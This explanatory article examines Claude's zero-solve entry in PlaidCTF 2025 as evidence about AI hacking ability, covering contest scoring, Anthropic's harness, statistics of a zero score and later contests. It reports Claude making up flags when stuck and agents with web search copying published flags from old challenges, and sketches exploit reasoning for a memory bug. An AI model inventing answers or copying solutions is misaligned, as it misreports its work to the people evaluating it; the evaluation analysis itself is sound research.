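# PlaidCTF as a marker of the limits of AI hacking ability

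## How PlaidCTF works and why it ranks among the hardest contests

PlaidCTF is a weekend hacking competition that the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, Carnegie Mellon University's student hacking team, has run online since the early 2010s. Players have long considered it one of the hardest open contests. In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic entered its language model Claude, which solved none of the challenges, and people have since cited that result as a sign of the limits of AI hacking ability at the time. A competitor wrote in May 2026 that PlaidCTF no longer runs, so there may never be a second attempt to compare with it.

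### Flags, formats and challenge types

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a legal way to practise breaking into computers. The organisers build programs, websites and files with deliberate weaknesses and hide a short string of text, the flag, behind each one. The report on picoCTF (2013), a Carnegie Mellon contest for school students, lists the usual hiding places: on a server, inside encrypted text, or in a compiled program. Teams submit the flags they find for points. The elegance of an attack doesn't affect the score, and a team that finds a weakness but can't exploit it earns no points for it.

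PlaidCTF uses the jeopardy format, in which teams pick from a board of separate challenges, solve them in any order and never touch one another's machines. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account, describes the other common format, attack and defence, in which every team runs its own server with the same flawed services and tries to steal flags from its rivals while patching its own copy without breaking it. Teams in that format can also record the traffic that reaches their server, find an opponent's working attack and replay it against everyone else, which jeopardy teams cannot do.

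Challenges fall into a few types. In binary exploitation, the organisers run a compiled program on their server and usually give teams a copy. The team looks for an input that makes the program mishandle its memory, then exploits that error to get the flag from the server. Reverse engineering also starts from a compiled program without its source code, but the team has to work out how the program behaves, for instance which input it accepts as correct. Web challenges involve a site with a flaw that lets the team reach data or pages an ordinary visitor can't. Cryptography challenges provide text encrypted with a cipher that the author applied incorrectly. Forensics, a smaller category, involves recovering information from sources such as damaged disks and recorded network traffic.

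Harder challenges are worth more points. Notes on PlaidCTF 2014 by the hacking group fail0verflow list a forensics challenge worth 400 points and a web challenge worth 800. Many contests now start each challenge at its maximum value and lower it as more teams solve it, which is the default in rCTF's *Scoring providers*, part of a software package for running CTFs. PlaidCTF's recent scoreboards have many round totals, which suggest fixed point values.

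### The team behind the contest

The Plaid Parliament of Pwning ("pwning" is hacker slang for taking control of a machine) formed in 2009. Its reputation rests on its record in the CTF at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, which players widely regard as the most prestigious CTF. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON*, the team's victory in August 2025 was its ninth in 13 years. It came second in the other four years. It won the last four titles as part of a joint team, the Maple Mallard Magistrates, with the University of British Columbia's student club Maple Bacon and hackers from Theori, a company founded by Carnegie Mellon alumni.

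The tally did not grow in 2026 because members of the winning team had become organisers of the DEF CON contest. They bid for and got a fixed four-year term under the name Benevolent Bureau of Birds (UBC, 2026). Blue Water won the August 2026 final after three second places in a row, Georgia Tech reported.

The people who wrote PlaidCTF's challenges were, for over a decade, about the strongest players in the field. They also write beginner problems for picoCTF, but PlaidCTF is the contest they set for other serious teams. Wallarm's *Plaid CTF*, a sponsor's notice, lists it as one of only ten competitions that could qualify a team for the 2016 DEF CON final.

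### Size, and how CTFtime ranks teams

The 2025 edition ran online for 48 hours from the evening of 4 April (UTC) and had a rating weight of 100 on CTFtime, the website that lists CTFs and ranks teams across them. CTFtime's tables for PlaidCTF list 530 teams in 2021 and 486 in 2024.

A rating weight sets how much a contest counts towards the yearly team ranking. CTFtime's *Rating is counted per-year* defines the ingredients: the weight, the team's points, the winner's points, the team's place, and the number of teams that scored above zero. For nearly every team in the PlaidCTF tables, the arithmetic comes down to this:

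rating = weight × (team's points ÷ winner's points + 1 ÷ place)

A winner gets twice the weight, since both terms in the bracket equal 1. The 2024 winner, HypeBoy, received 190.38 rating points, so the weight that year must have been 95.19. The runner-up, kalmarunionen, scored 3,116 points to HypeBoy's 3,736, and the formula gives (3116 ÷ 3736 + 1 ÷ 2) × 95.19 = 126.99, which matches the table. The formula also gives the correct rating for the 2021 runner-up, 137.23.

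The number of teams hardly affects ratings, although published versions of the formula include it. vee1e's home-made rating calculator, *ctftimer.curses*, has an extra factor that depends on a team's place relative to the total number of teams. In the PlaidCTF tables, that factor has no visible effect until last place, where the rating halves (place 486 in 2024 and place 530 in 2021). Most likely, the site divides by 1 plus the fraction place ÷ total and rounds the fraction down to a whole number, so it is zero for every team above last place.

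The same method recovers the weights of earlier editions from CTFtime's 2013 table and from those for 2016 and 2017.

| Year | Teams listed | Winner's points | Runner-up's points | Weight (half the winner's rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 415 | 3,663 | 3,570 | 80.00 |
| 2016 | 812 | 4,392 | 4,233 | 87.08 |
| 2017 | 550 | 5,687 | 4,687 | 87.08 |
| 2021 | 530 | 6,111 | 5,361 | 99.64 |
| 2024 | 486 | 3,736 | 3,116 | 95.19 |

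Only a team's ten best results each year count toward its rating, so strong teams have good reason to enter highly weighted contests. A win at PlaidCTF 2025 was worth 200 rating points, compared with at most 50 for a win at a brand-new contest.

### What the weight measures

That limit on new contests comes from the voting rules. Players set most weights, and CTFtime's administrators set the rest. According to CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?*, votes can come from members of the previous year's top 50 teams and of teams that scored in the contest and have played at least two events, but not from the organisers or the winning team. A first-time contest can get a weight of at most 25, and after that a jeopardy contest can rise to at most 1.5 times its previous year's weight. However hard its challenges, a new contest would need about five editions of near-perfect votes to reach 100.

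A contest's CTFtime weight reflects the standing it has built up among players over years, and difficulty is only one influence on it. In the comments under one contest's vote in August 2025, several players justified a high weight by saying the contest was hard. Two others, who had liked or nearly liked the event, marked it down to 35 and 30 because the organisers had released a challenge that nobody could solve. The weights can look odd as difficulty scores. DawgCTF, whose organisers call it introductory, had a weight of 69 in 2025, while the qualifying round for DEF CON had 63.22 in 2026. ångstromCTF, which is mainly for high school students, gave its 2023 winner 172.6 rating points, which implies a weight of 86.3.

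CTFtime generally carries over an event's weight from the previous year, so PlaidCTF's weight of 100 in April 2025 most likely reflects players' opinions of earlier editions, not of the challenges Claude faced, which they had not yet seen. Still, PlaidCTF has been rated highly over the long term. In October 2025, CTFtime gave it an average weight of 89.26 over 15 editions, compared with 78.60 for the DEF CON qualifier.

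The scoreboards are a better guide to difficulty. At ångstromCTF in 2023, the first five teams all finished on 3,230 points, presumably because they had solved every challenge. At PlaidCTF in 2024, the runner-up was 620 points behind the winner, and only twelve teams, including the winner, scored more than half the winning total. Nearly 70 teams ended on 50 or 51 points, probably from solving one easy challenge. Everyone from place 171 down, about two thirds of the field, had exactly 1 point, as did about two thirds of the field in 2021. That point seems to come from a token task for checking that the submission system works, because most of the other totals end in 1 or 6, which suggests that nearly every team had collected it.

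Some of those one-point finishes probably came from teams that barely competed. RPISEC came 31st in 2021 with 1,901 points but finished with 1 point in 2024, and TSG went from 22nd place to 1 point. Neither team is likely to have lost its skill. More probably, a member or two registered and looked around but had other plans for the weekend. The tables show how many teams made progress, but not how many seriously tried.

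### What a solver has to work out

PlaidCTF's task descriptions give players little help. Some are short stories. In one from the 2018–2021 editions, which pwn.college's *PlaidCTF* archives in playable form, the player falls into a children's sandbox and has to dig a way out. Most of the hint is a pun, since programmers also use "sandbox" to mean a restricted space in which untrusted code can run. The 400-point forensics challenge of 2014, called zfs, came with the contents of a stolen disk and a warning that some of the data was corrupted. ZFS is a file system, a scheme for laying out files on a disk, so the solver presumably had to know the layout well enough to work around the damage. For the 800-point web challenge, players got the addresses of a company's login page and of another site that the company's administrator liked to visit at work. The description mentions no flaw in either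 site, but the second address suggests an attack through the administrator's browser, using one site to get into the other.

A good example of a full account of the reasoning comes from a different contest, the 2025 DEF CON finals. A player on the Friendly Maltese Citizens, the team that had come third at PlaidCTF the year before, wrote it for SRLabs. The challenge, Jukebooox, was a simulated jukebox to which players could upload songs. In its second stage, a simulated laptop recorded each song to a simulated hard disk and let the player download the recording. The team had the laptop's software only in compiled form.

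The team soon saw in that code that, under one condition, the program released the block of memory describing the disk and then kept using it. This bug, called a use-after-free, is dangerous because an attacker can put new contents into the released block, and the program will use them as if they were the original data. But the team couldn't trigger the condition, which required at least 16 failed writes to the disk, because nothing in an ordinary song caused any.

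The intended solution was a song that would make the simulated hard disk fail. Real hard disks have sensors that detect a shock and move the reading head to safety, and researchers showed in 2018 that certain sounds can set those sensors off. The challenge's author had built this effect into the simulation.

Controlling the released block let the team redirect the program, but they still did not know where to send it, because modern systems change the location of code in memory each time a program starts. They first needed to read an address from the running program. The system's memory manager leaves some of its own addresses in a block when it releases it, and the team could make the laptop's download function, meant for recordings, return what was stored there. Once they knew one address, they could calculate the others and take control.

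Solving the challenge takes all of these discoveries. Someone who spots the memory error but knows nothing about disk sensors can't use it, and someone who triggers the error without leaking an address only crashes the program. The knowledge also comes from fields that are rarely combined, such as acoustics and memory manager internals. The Friendly Maltese Citizens didn't work out the acoustic step during the contest. They got past it with an audio file from another team's recorded attack, which would not have been available at PlaidCTF, and learned afterwards why the file worked.

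## Claude's entry in April 2025 and how it failed

PlaidCTF was the fifth of seven hacking contests that Anthropic entered with Claude between February and June 2025. The company's Frontier Red Team, a group of about 15 researchers, ran the entries. Goldman reported in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Fortune, 2025) that the team tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and that its job includes publicising its findings.

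Keane Lucas, the researcher behind the entries, is a former US Air Force cyber officer with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. In Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, he says he started on a whim when he noticed in a hotel that picoCTF had begun and wondered whether Claude could do some of the challenges. That doesn't quite match Anthropic's own list, which starts with a defence contest a month before picoCTF. Perhaps Lucas meant that picoCTF was his first capture-the-flag contest.

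Anthropic gave its reasons for the project in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), an August post that the team's blog lists as "Claude Does Cyber Competitions". Public contests offer a human baseline, because students and professionals face the same challenges under the same deadline. They last for days, so the model has to keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. A few days is also too short to improve a model, although staff can still try new prompts, so the result is a snapshot of what the model can do at that moment. And the challenges are new, so Claude can't have seen the answers in its training data. (That last reason matters more for the good results than for PlaidCTF. Memorised answers could inflate a score, but they can't explain a zero.)

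### The seven results

| Contest | Dates in 2025 | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), western qualifier | 8 February | defence contest | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF | 7–17 March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| HackTheBox AI vs Human | 14–16 March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| CCDC, western regional | two days from 28 March | defence contest | 6th of 9 |
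| PlaidCTF | 4–6 April | 0 | not published |
| DEF CON CTF qualifier | 12–14 April | 0 | not published |
| Airbnb | 24–26 June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Anthropic says Claude was "often placing in the top 25% of competitors", which is true of three of the seven contests (picoCTF, HackTheBox and Airbnb). In the two defence contests, college teams keep a network running while the organisers' hackers attack it. Claude's task was somewhat easier than the students' because the hackers attacked it less aggressively in the qualifier, and in the regional round it didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras.

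Claude finished in the top 3% of picoCTF but solved nothing in PlaidCTF 18 days later. Both contests come from Carnegie Mellon and use the same format and many of the same challenge types, but picoCTF starts at beginner level.

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, co-organised the Hack The Box contest and wanted to make it easy for AI teams to take part. According to Petrov and Volkov's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), the organisers therefore used only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that a team could solve on its own computer. They set the difficulty so that one of their existing agents (language models that run commands and tools in a loop towards a goal, with little or no human help) would solve about half. The AI teams did far better than that. Five of the eight solved 19 challenges, according to Hack The Box's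 *AI vs Human* (2025), so Claude's 19 out of 20 was a typical score for an AI team.

### How a challenge reached Claude

Anthropic's description of its set-up comes almost entirely from contests other than PlaidCTF, mainly picoCTF and HackTheBox. At picoCTF, Lucas began by pasting the first challenge into Claude.ai, the chat website. Claude needed a third-party tool, and solved the challenge immediately after he downloaded it. For part of the contest, a researcher kept copying information into the chat and discussing the challenges with Claude, and its score rose most slowly during this period. Claude progressed much faster when it had access to Kali Linux, an operating system that includes many hacking tools.

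By HackTheBox, a week after picoCTF opened, the team had a harness, meaning software around the model that gives it files, tools and a way to submit flags. As far as Anthropic describes it, an entry went like this:

1. A researcher started a script and left it alone. He did so 32 minutes late, because he was moving into a new apartment, and then went back to moving boxes.
2. The script ran several copies of Claude at once, each on a different challenge. There were fewer copies than challenges, since Anthropic wonders in its post how much faster it would have been with one for each of the 20.
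3. Each copy opened the challenge files itself and worked on them with its tools.
4. When a copy judged that it had the flag, it submitted it without asking anyone.

Axios also reports that Lucas entered a few contests using only Claude.ai and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that when staff stepped in, it was mostly to install software. Axios doesn't name the contests.

In the long defence contests, the team also had to work around Claude's limited context window. When a copy of Claude was about to run out of space, it wrote a summary of its progress to a file, and the next copy continued from there. This usually worked. But one server showed an animated aquarium made of text characters to everyone who connected, and the animation filled the context window. The summary passed to the next copy described the fish and left out the task of logging in. In the qualifier, Claude eventually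 stopped doing useful work and wrote pages of pseudo-philosophy about the nature of security.

PlaidCTF began less than three weeks after HackTheBox ended, so the team probably used a similar harness. But Anthropic doesn't describe the tools it used at PlaidCTF, the number of copies of Claude, the computing budget, or how much its staff helped.

It doesn't name the model either, but Claude almost certainly played PlaidCTF as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, unless the team used an unreleased model. Fortune (2025) reported on 6 March that Anthropic had released 3.7 Sonnet the week before, and Axios describes it as the company's most advanced available model at the time of the contests. The next generation, Claude 4, came out in May. The February contest came before 3.7 Sonnet's release and the Airbnb contest came after Claude 4's, so the seven results may well cover three generations of model.

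### Why the harness matters

A harness that suits one contest can fail badly in another, as Palisade found that March. Its entry in one Hack The Box contest, standard Claude Code with a prompt about solving CTF challenges, solved 19 of the 20 challenges, as many as Anthropic's team. A week later, Palisade entered Claude Code in Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest, where it solved 5 of 62. Petrov and Volkov attributed the low score to their harness, which they had not designed to interact with external machines, as about two thirds of the challenges required. CAI, a rival agent that its developers had spent about 500 hours on, solved 20.

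The same problem could have affected Claude at PlaidCTF, where binary exploitation and web challenges normally require attacking the organisers' server. At HackTheBox, Claude only needed to read files and submit flags. If the team reused that set-up unchanged, Claude could not have solved a large share of the challenges.

But this probably isn't the whole explanation. About 20 of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges did not need an external machine, and Palisade's agent solved at most five of those. PlaidCTF also had reverse engineering challenges, which players can mostly work on offline, and Claude solved none of them.

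### What happened at PlaidCTF

Anthropic reported that Claude "couldn't solve any of the challenges despite numerous attempts." Its account of the contest itself is two sentences long, including the one that introduces PlaidCTF. Later in the post, the company says about 70% of the teams also solved nothing.

"Numerous attempts" could mean dozens of runs at each challenge or a single run at each of many challenges, and a run could have lasted ten minutes or ten hours. The phrase does rule out one explanation for the failure, that the team registered and hardly tried.

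The only other detail about Claude's behaviour is in the abstract of Lucas's talk at the DEF CON convention on 9 August, *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (2025), which lists "making up flags for PlaidCTF when stuck" among Claude's "entertaining fails".

Flags are easy to invent because they usually follow a fixed pattern, such as the contest's initials followed by a phrase in curly brackets, often a joke about the challenge. A language model can write a plausible flag without having found the weakness, but the scoring system compares the submission with the real flag and rejects it if they don't match. Lucas doesn't say in the abstract how many flags Claude made up, or whether Claude submitted them or only presented them to its operators as answers.

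Other people have also seen models invent flags. One entrant at HackTheBox, who used Claude Code along with another agent, told Petrov and Volkov that he spent much of his prompt-writing trying to stop the model from guessing flags from the meaning of the challenge. In a post on the 2026 RITSEC contest, sylvie.fyi calls hallucinated flags "by far the most obvious tell" that a team had left the work to AI. So the invented flags don't show much about PlaidCTF in particular, except that Claude got stuck there. They may have made the result slightly worse, though, if a false flag ended a run before Claude had solved the challenge.

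Anthropic's tests of its next generation of models hint at how Claude got stuck. In *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Pattern Labs report that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach "instead of persisting with failed, unchanging approaches". This implies that earlier models tended to repeat ideas that weren't working. On a challenge that requires several separate discoveries, that habit would make extra attempts much less useful. The tests didn't involve PlaidCTF, so the connection is a guess.

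There is less outside evidence for the PlaidCTF result than for HackTheBox. Petrov and Volkov's HackTheBox results include a team called FCT, the only one from a leading AI company, which solved 19 challenges and came 30th. Anthropic reports the same figures for Claude, so FCT was almost certainly its team. For PlaidCTF, Anthropic gives no team name to check against the scoreboard. But there is little reason to doubt that Claude solved nothing, because the result weakens the argument Lucas made in his talk, that AI agents were already better at simulated attacks than many security professionals realised.

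### Thirteen solves in an hour, then two in two days

The Airbnb contest in June was an invitation-only event for technology companies, with teams of up to five people. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first 60 minutes and climbed to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and dropped to 39th.

The HackTheBox contest went similarly, on a smaller scale. Axios describes a contest, evidently this one, in which Claude solved 11 of 20 challenges in ten minutes and five more in the next ten. Anthropic found that Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Some of that speed came from running several copies of Claude at once. Equally fast human players told Petrov and Volkov that they knew the standard techniques from long experience, which suggests that recognising a known type of problem helped with many of the challenges.

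Claude either solved a challenge quickly or, in most cases, didn't solve it at all. In a contest with a wide range of difficulty, this means its score rises early and then stays the same for a long time. PlaidCTF has very few easy challenges, so Claude could easily fail to score there at all with the same ability.

Difficulty seems a better explanation for the flat line than the length of the contest. Claude's performance did decline during the defence contests, where it had to keep track of one network for many hours, but in a jeopardy contest a new copy of Claude can start on each challenge. Anthropic also found that Claude usually struggled with the same tasks as the human teams. The only HackTheBox challenge that Claude missed was one that no other AI team solved either. It was also the challenge that the fewest humans solved, with about 14% of the participating teams succeeding.

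### The forecast for the DEF CON qualifier

Six days after PlaidCTF ended, Claude entered the qualifying round for the DEF CON CTF. According to Carnegie Mellon University, that year's twelve finalists came from more than 2,300 teams. Anthropic writes that it did not expect Claude to do well, given its performance at PlaidCTF, and Claude again solved no challenges.

This forecast is the earliest use of PlaidCTF as a marker of what Claude couldn't do. It was based on the expectation that two contests of similar standing, a week apart, would give similar results. The forecast was correct, but anyone who knew both contests would probably have made the same guess, and Anthropic reported it months later, without a probability.

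The second zero is also weaker evidence than an independent result would be, because the team most likely entered the same model with much the same harness, and a fault in the set-up would have spoiled both results. The second zero does make it less likely that Claude failed because of bad luck with one weekend's challenges.

### How the press reported it

Axios had an exclusive preview before Lucas's talk, and its story focused on Claude's success. It reported that the model had been "quietly outperforming nearly all of its human competitors in basic hacking competitions". The word "basic" is important because the article mentions neither PlaidCTF nor the DEF CON qualifier. The failures it does include are the aquarium and the last HackTheBox challenge.

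Fortune's coverage was more balanced. Three days after the talk, Goldman wrote in the newsletter *Hacker, bodyguard, target* (2025) that Claude sometimes matched elite human teams on simple challenges but "lagged badly on the hardest problems". In her September feature on the red team, she mentions the invented flags as one of Claude's "humorous failures". She doesn't name PlaidCTF in either article or say that Claude failed to solve a single challenge in two of the hardest contests.

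## What a score of zero can and cannot show

By Anthropic's count, about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF did no better than Claude, so solving one challenge would have put Claude in roughly the top 30%.

### Who counts as a team

Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted teams. CTFtime's table for 2024 lists no teams with zero points, so the teams that solved nothing are presumably the 317 that finished with only the token point. They made up 65% of the field, which is close to Anthropic's figure for 2025.

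The 2025 results of individual teams on CTFtime also fit the 70% figure. The team in 248th place had 43 points, and the teams in 279th and 626th place each had 1 point. So between 248 and 278 teams scored more than one point. If they made up 30% of the field, about 830 to 930 teams took part, which is plausible for a contest that had 812 teams in 2016.

A place in the top 30% is less impressive than it sounds. The 248th team's rating implies that the winner scored about 4,335 points, so the 248th team had about 1% of the winning total. Solving one low-point challenge would have moved Claude past most of the field but left it about as far behind the winner as before.

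As in 2024, many of these teams probably never played seriously. Even at picoCTF, only 6,533 of the 10,460 teams solved at least one challenge, and most of the other 38% had presumably signed up without seriously playing. If the same share of PlaidCTF teams didn't seriously play, about half of those that did solved something. This is a guess, since the two contests attract different people, but it suggests that Claude finished in the lower half of the teams that seriously played.

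### The floor effect

When a test is too hard for its weaker entrants, they all get the bottom score, however much they differ from one another. This is a floor effect. A simple model of it gives every challenge a difficulty and every entrant an ability, and sets

chance of a solve = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

where e is about 2.718. An entrant whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The table applies the formula to a contest with 20 equally hard challenges.

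| Difficulty minus ability | Chance of solving a given challenge | Expected solves out of 20 | Chance of solving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.13 | 87% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.36 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.95 | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 1 | 27% | 5.4 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 10 | about 1 in a million |

Each row represents the same improvement in ability over the row above. But narrowing the gap from 5 to 4 adds less than a quarter of a solve, while narrowing it from 1 to 0 adds more than four and a half. A model whose gap narrowed from 5 to 4 between two contests would score zero both times in about 61% of cases. Someone who saw only the scoreboard would then think nothing had changed, and would be surprised by a jump a few steps later.

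According to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, AI agents at Cyber Apocalypse had a 50% success rate on challenges that took the top human teams about 78 minutes, and their success rate fell as the human time rose. If that trend held, agents would be much less likely to solve a challenge that takes a top team a whole day.

Scores rose fast at BSidesSF, an easy-to-medium contest in San Francisco. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account by the security consultancy Include Security, reports that only the winning team came close to solving everything in 2025. A year later 16 teams solved everything, although the challenges were not much easier. The consultancy's player, who came fifth in 2025 playing solo, estimated that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. Better models were only part of the change, because the top teams had also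 automated the whole process. By then the contest had the opposite problem, a ceiling, and only speed separated its best teams.

### How little zero out of twenty rules out

Suppose Claude had the same chance p of solving each of n challenges, and that each outcome was independent of the rest. The chance of solving none is then (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still gives this at least a 5% chance is the usual 95% upper bound:

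p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 challenges, the upper bound on the solve rate is about 14%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of challenges at PlaidCTF 2025, but the bound doesn't depend on it very strongly. It would be 26% for 10 challenges and 9.5% for 30. A model with a 14% solve rate would average nearly three solves in a contest of 20, but it would still score zero about 5% of the time, which is just often enough that the usual standard doesn't rule it out.

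The challenges were not equally hard. The bound still holds for the average solve rate, but a low average is compatible with a good chance of solving one particular challenge. If Claude had a 50% chance on one easy challenge and no chance on the other 19, its average would be 2.5% and it would score zero half the time. PlaidCTF may well have been a bit like this, given how many teams in 2024 seem to have solved one easy challenge and nothing else.

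Dependence between the attempts weakens the evidence from a zero even more. Suppose there was a 30% chance that a fault in the harness stopped every run, for example because Claude couldn't connect to the organisers' servers. Then even a perfect hacker would score zero at least 30% of the time, so a zero couldn't rule out any solve rate at the 95% level. The same is true whenever the chance of such a fault is above 5%.

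A risk of that size is plausible. In the first of the two defence contests, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, which hurt its performance. The mistake didn't stop Claude completely, but the same team made it only two months before PlaidCTF.

Repeated runs don't lower the bound much either, because a model that misreads a challenge on the first run is likely to misread it on the tenth. Ten runs at each of 20 challenges are therefore much weaker evidence than one run at each of 200 challenges, which would bring the bound down to 1.5%.

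### What the result is worth as evidence

The contest has strengths as a test. It had the fresh challenges and fixed deadline that Anthropic wanted, and it also had human competitors, whose results show whether the tasks were solvable, which a private benchmark can leave unknown. At least 248 teams scored beyond the token point, so Claude's zero can't be explained by every challenge being broken or impossible.

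Claude's score of zero is decent evidence that it wasn't close to PlaidCTF's level, but almost no evidence about how far below it was. In the model above, an entrant with a gap of 5 scores zero 87% of the time and an entrant with a gap of 2 does so 8% of the time, which makes a zero about 11 times as likely with the larger gap. A zero is only about 1.3 times as likely with a gap of 5 as with a gap of 4.

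Allowing for the 30% risk of a harness fault reduces the 11 to 1 ratio to about 2.6 to 1, so the missing details of Anthropic's set-up matter a great deal. A second entry with a different, documented harness would have been more informative than another ten challenges.

Claude progressed faster at picoCTF when it had Kali Linux, which suggests that the set-up can change a score substantially. The comparison isn't controlled, because Claude faced different challenges in each period and a person copying text into a chat is slow regardless of the model's ability.

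*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, using older models. Its harness looks up relevant notes from past contests and gives the model an interactive command line with hacking tools. On a fixed set of 100 challenges, the harness raised the number of solves from 39 to 73. Switching to OpenAI's stronger o1 model then added 11 more, so the harness made a bigger difference than the model in this test, though fewer unsolved challenges remained by then. On a harder set, the harness more than doubled the number of solves.

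A gain like that would not reliably have gotten Claude a solve at PlaidCTF. If better tools had doubled a solve rate of 1.8%, the chance of a zero over 20 challenges would have fallen from 70% to 48%. Doubling the rate helps much less at the bottom of the curve than in the middle. But tools sometimes make a whole class of challenges solvable for the first time, and the model's smooth curve doesn't describe that case.

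The scoring also ignores partial progress. A run that found the memory error in a program but couldn't work out where to redirect execution gets the same zero as a run that never understood the file. Those two failures would support very different predictions about the next model. Anthropic presumably has logs that would distinguish them, but its post doesn't discuss those logs.

### Whether AI fails where people fail

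If Claude mostly struggles where people do, as Anthropic found, then it scored zero at PlaidCTF for the same reasons that people find the contest hard.

Anthropic's evidence is one data point: the HackTheBox challenge that Claude missed was also the hardest for humans. A random pick from the 20 challenges would have been the humans' hardest one time in 20, so the match probably isn't a coincidence. But about 20 human teams (14%) solved that challenge, and none of the eight AI teams did. The AI teams may have shared a weakness, perhaps because many of them relied on similar models.

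There are also clear exceptions. An animated aquarium that would not have stopped any human team kept an AI from logging in to a server. At BSidesSF in 2026, AI agents solved binary exploitation challenges that Include Security's player thought would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier, but they had trouble with a few that involved finding facts in public sources.

Players from Organizers, a semi-retired top team, gave Include Security a more useful account of what makes a challenge hard for AI. They named guesswork that little training data covers, which human players dislike, and the internals of poorly documented software, especially where the documentation contradicts the code. Challenges that involve attacking some kinds of cipher are also harder for AI because fewer people have published solutions to them. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI therefore overlap,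 but AI seems to depend more on how much people have written about a problem.

PlaidCTF's challenges are probably hard in both ways, since they were written for experts who already knew the standard tricks. But the claim that Claude failed only where humans failed doesn't fit the scoreboard very well, because about 250 teams or more solved at least one challenge that weekend and Claude solved none.

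### Contest difficulty and real attacks

People who cite the zero usually care about real break-ins, and there is a decent case that CTF skills carry over to them. Ji and colleagues argue that well-designed challenges cover most real-world security scenarios, and that leading contests may involve flaws unknown to the software's maker. Include Security agrees that challenge writers often model challenges on real bugs. It adds that successful AI searches for new vulnerabilities often make the task resemble a CTF challenge by narrowing the search to a small piece of code and describing earlier flaws.

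The consultancy's main argument goes the other way. It lists five differences between a contest and a penetration test, a job in which a client pays hackers to look for weaknesses:

- A challenge has one target and an intended route to it, while a tester searches a large system for many separate faults.
- A correct flag proves success at once. A tester may need to know the client's business to tell whether exposed data is a fault or is meant to be public.
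- A typical challenge is a single program or about 200 lines of encryption code. A client's system can have millions of lines, some of which the tester never sees.
- Testers have to explain their findings and judge how serious they are.
- A player who breaks the rules risks disqualification, whereas a tester who strays outside the agreed scope can do serious harm.

Include Security sells penetration tests, so it has an interest in concluding that AI still needs experienced people. Some of the differences it lists also apply to paid testers but not to criminals, who don't write reports for their victims or keep to an agreed scope. Only the first three differences make a real attack harder than a contest.

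A score of zero on PlaidCTF does not show that a model would fail to break into a company's network. PlaidCTF's challenges are meant to leave only difficult routes to each flag. A company's network has many possible ways in, and some are basic mistakes, such as outdated software. An attacker can skip the difficult routes and, as Anthropic notes, needs to succeed only once.

Two examples from Anthropic in the same period suggest that a model could score zero at PlaidCTF and still be useful to a criminal. In related research, Claude used customised tools to reproduce, in simulation, one of the costliest cyberattacks in history. Anthropic also banned a user with limited coding ability who had been developing malware with Claude's help. Neither case required the kind of skill that PlaidCTF tests. However, Anthropic doesn't say which versions of Claude were involved, and reproducing a known attack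 is easier than inventing one.

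## Whether elite contests still stop AI systems

PlaidCTF probably didn't run in 2026, so there is no direct evidence of how newer models would have done there. In other hard contests that did run, AI has gone from solving no challenges to solving some, often with human help.

### PlaidCTF in 2026

The evidence that PlaidCTF has stopped is one sentence in kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay published on 1 May by a player who had competed for TheHackersCrew, a top international team. The essay names PlaidCTF as an example of the best contests that "are not running anymore". The 2025 edition took place in early April, so an active player would probably have known about a 2026 edition by the time the essay appeared. But the essay cites no source, and PlaidCTF could still return.

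The essay is about AI ruining contests, but its author doesn't say that AI ended PlaidCTF, and quotes nobody from the Plaid Parliament of Pwning. Workload is at least as plausible an explanation for PlaidCTF's absence. Members of the team now help to run the DEF CON contest as part of the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, who, according to UBC, have to design everything from the challenges to the layout of the room. Their qualifier began on 22 May, about seven weeks later in the calendar than PlaidCTF the year before. UBC doesn't mention PlaidCTF, so the workload explanation is a guess. If it's right, PlaidCTF could be away until the Birds' four-year term ends in 2029.

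### Why the old challenges make a poor second test

Anyone with copies of the 2025 challenges could still test a newer model on them, but a solve would now be weaker evidence of hacking ability. Players publish their solutions after a contest, often with working code and the flag. A newer model may have seen those solutions in training, and an agent with web access can look them up.

*From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes CTFusion, a research project that measured how web search affects an agent's score on old challenges. The researchers gave an agent web search while it worked on NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 challenges from past university contests, and its solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use public information about the challenges, and in 63 of those the agent copied a flag.

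The project also compared old challenges with new ones from five live contests. Agents solved an average of 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Published solutions to the old challenges may not explain the whole difference, because the live challenges may also have been harder.

A fair re-run would need a model with no web access and training data that ended before April 2025. It could show whether Claude would have scored above zero with a better harness, but not how much newer models have improved.

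### GPT-5 in three live contests

The nearest thing to a repeat of Claude's entry came later in 2025, when Palisade Research entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three jeopardy contests. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, report the results:

| Contest | CTFtime weight | GPT-5's place |
|---|---|---|
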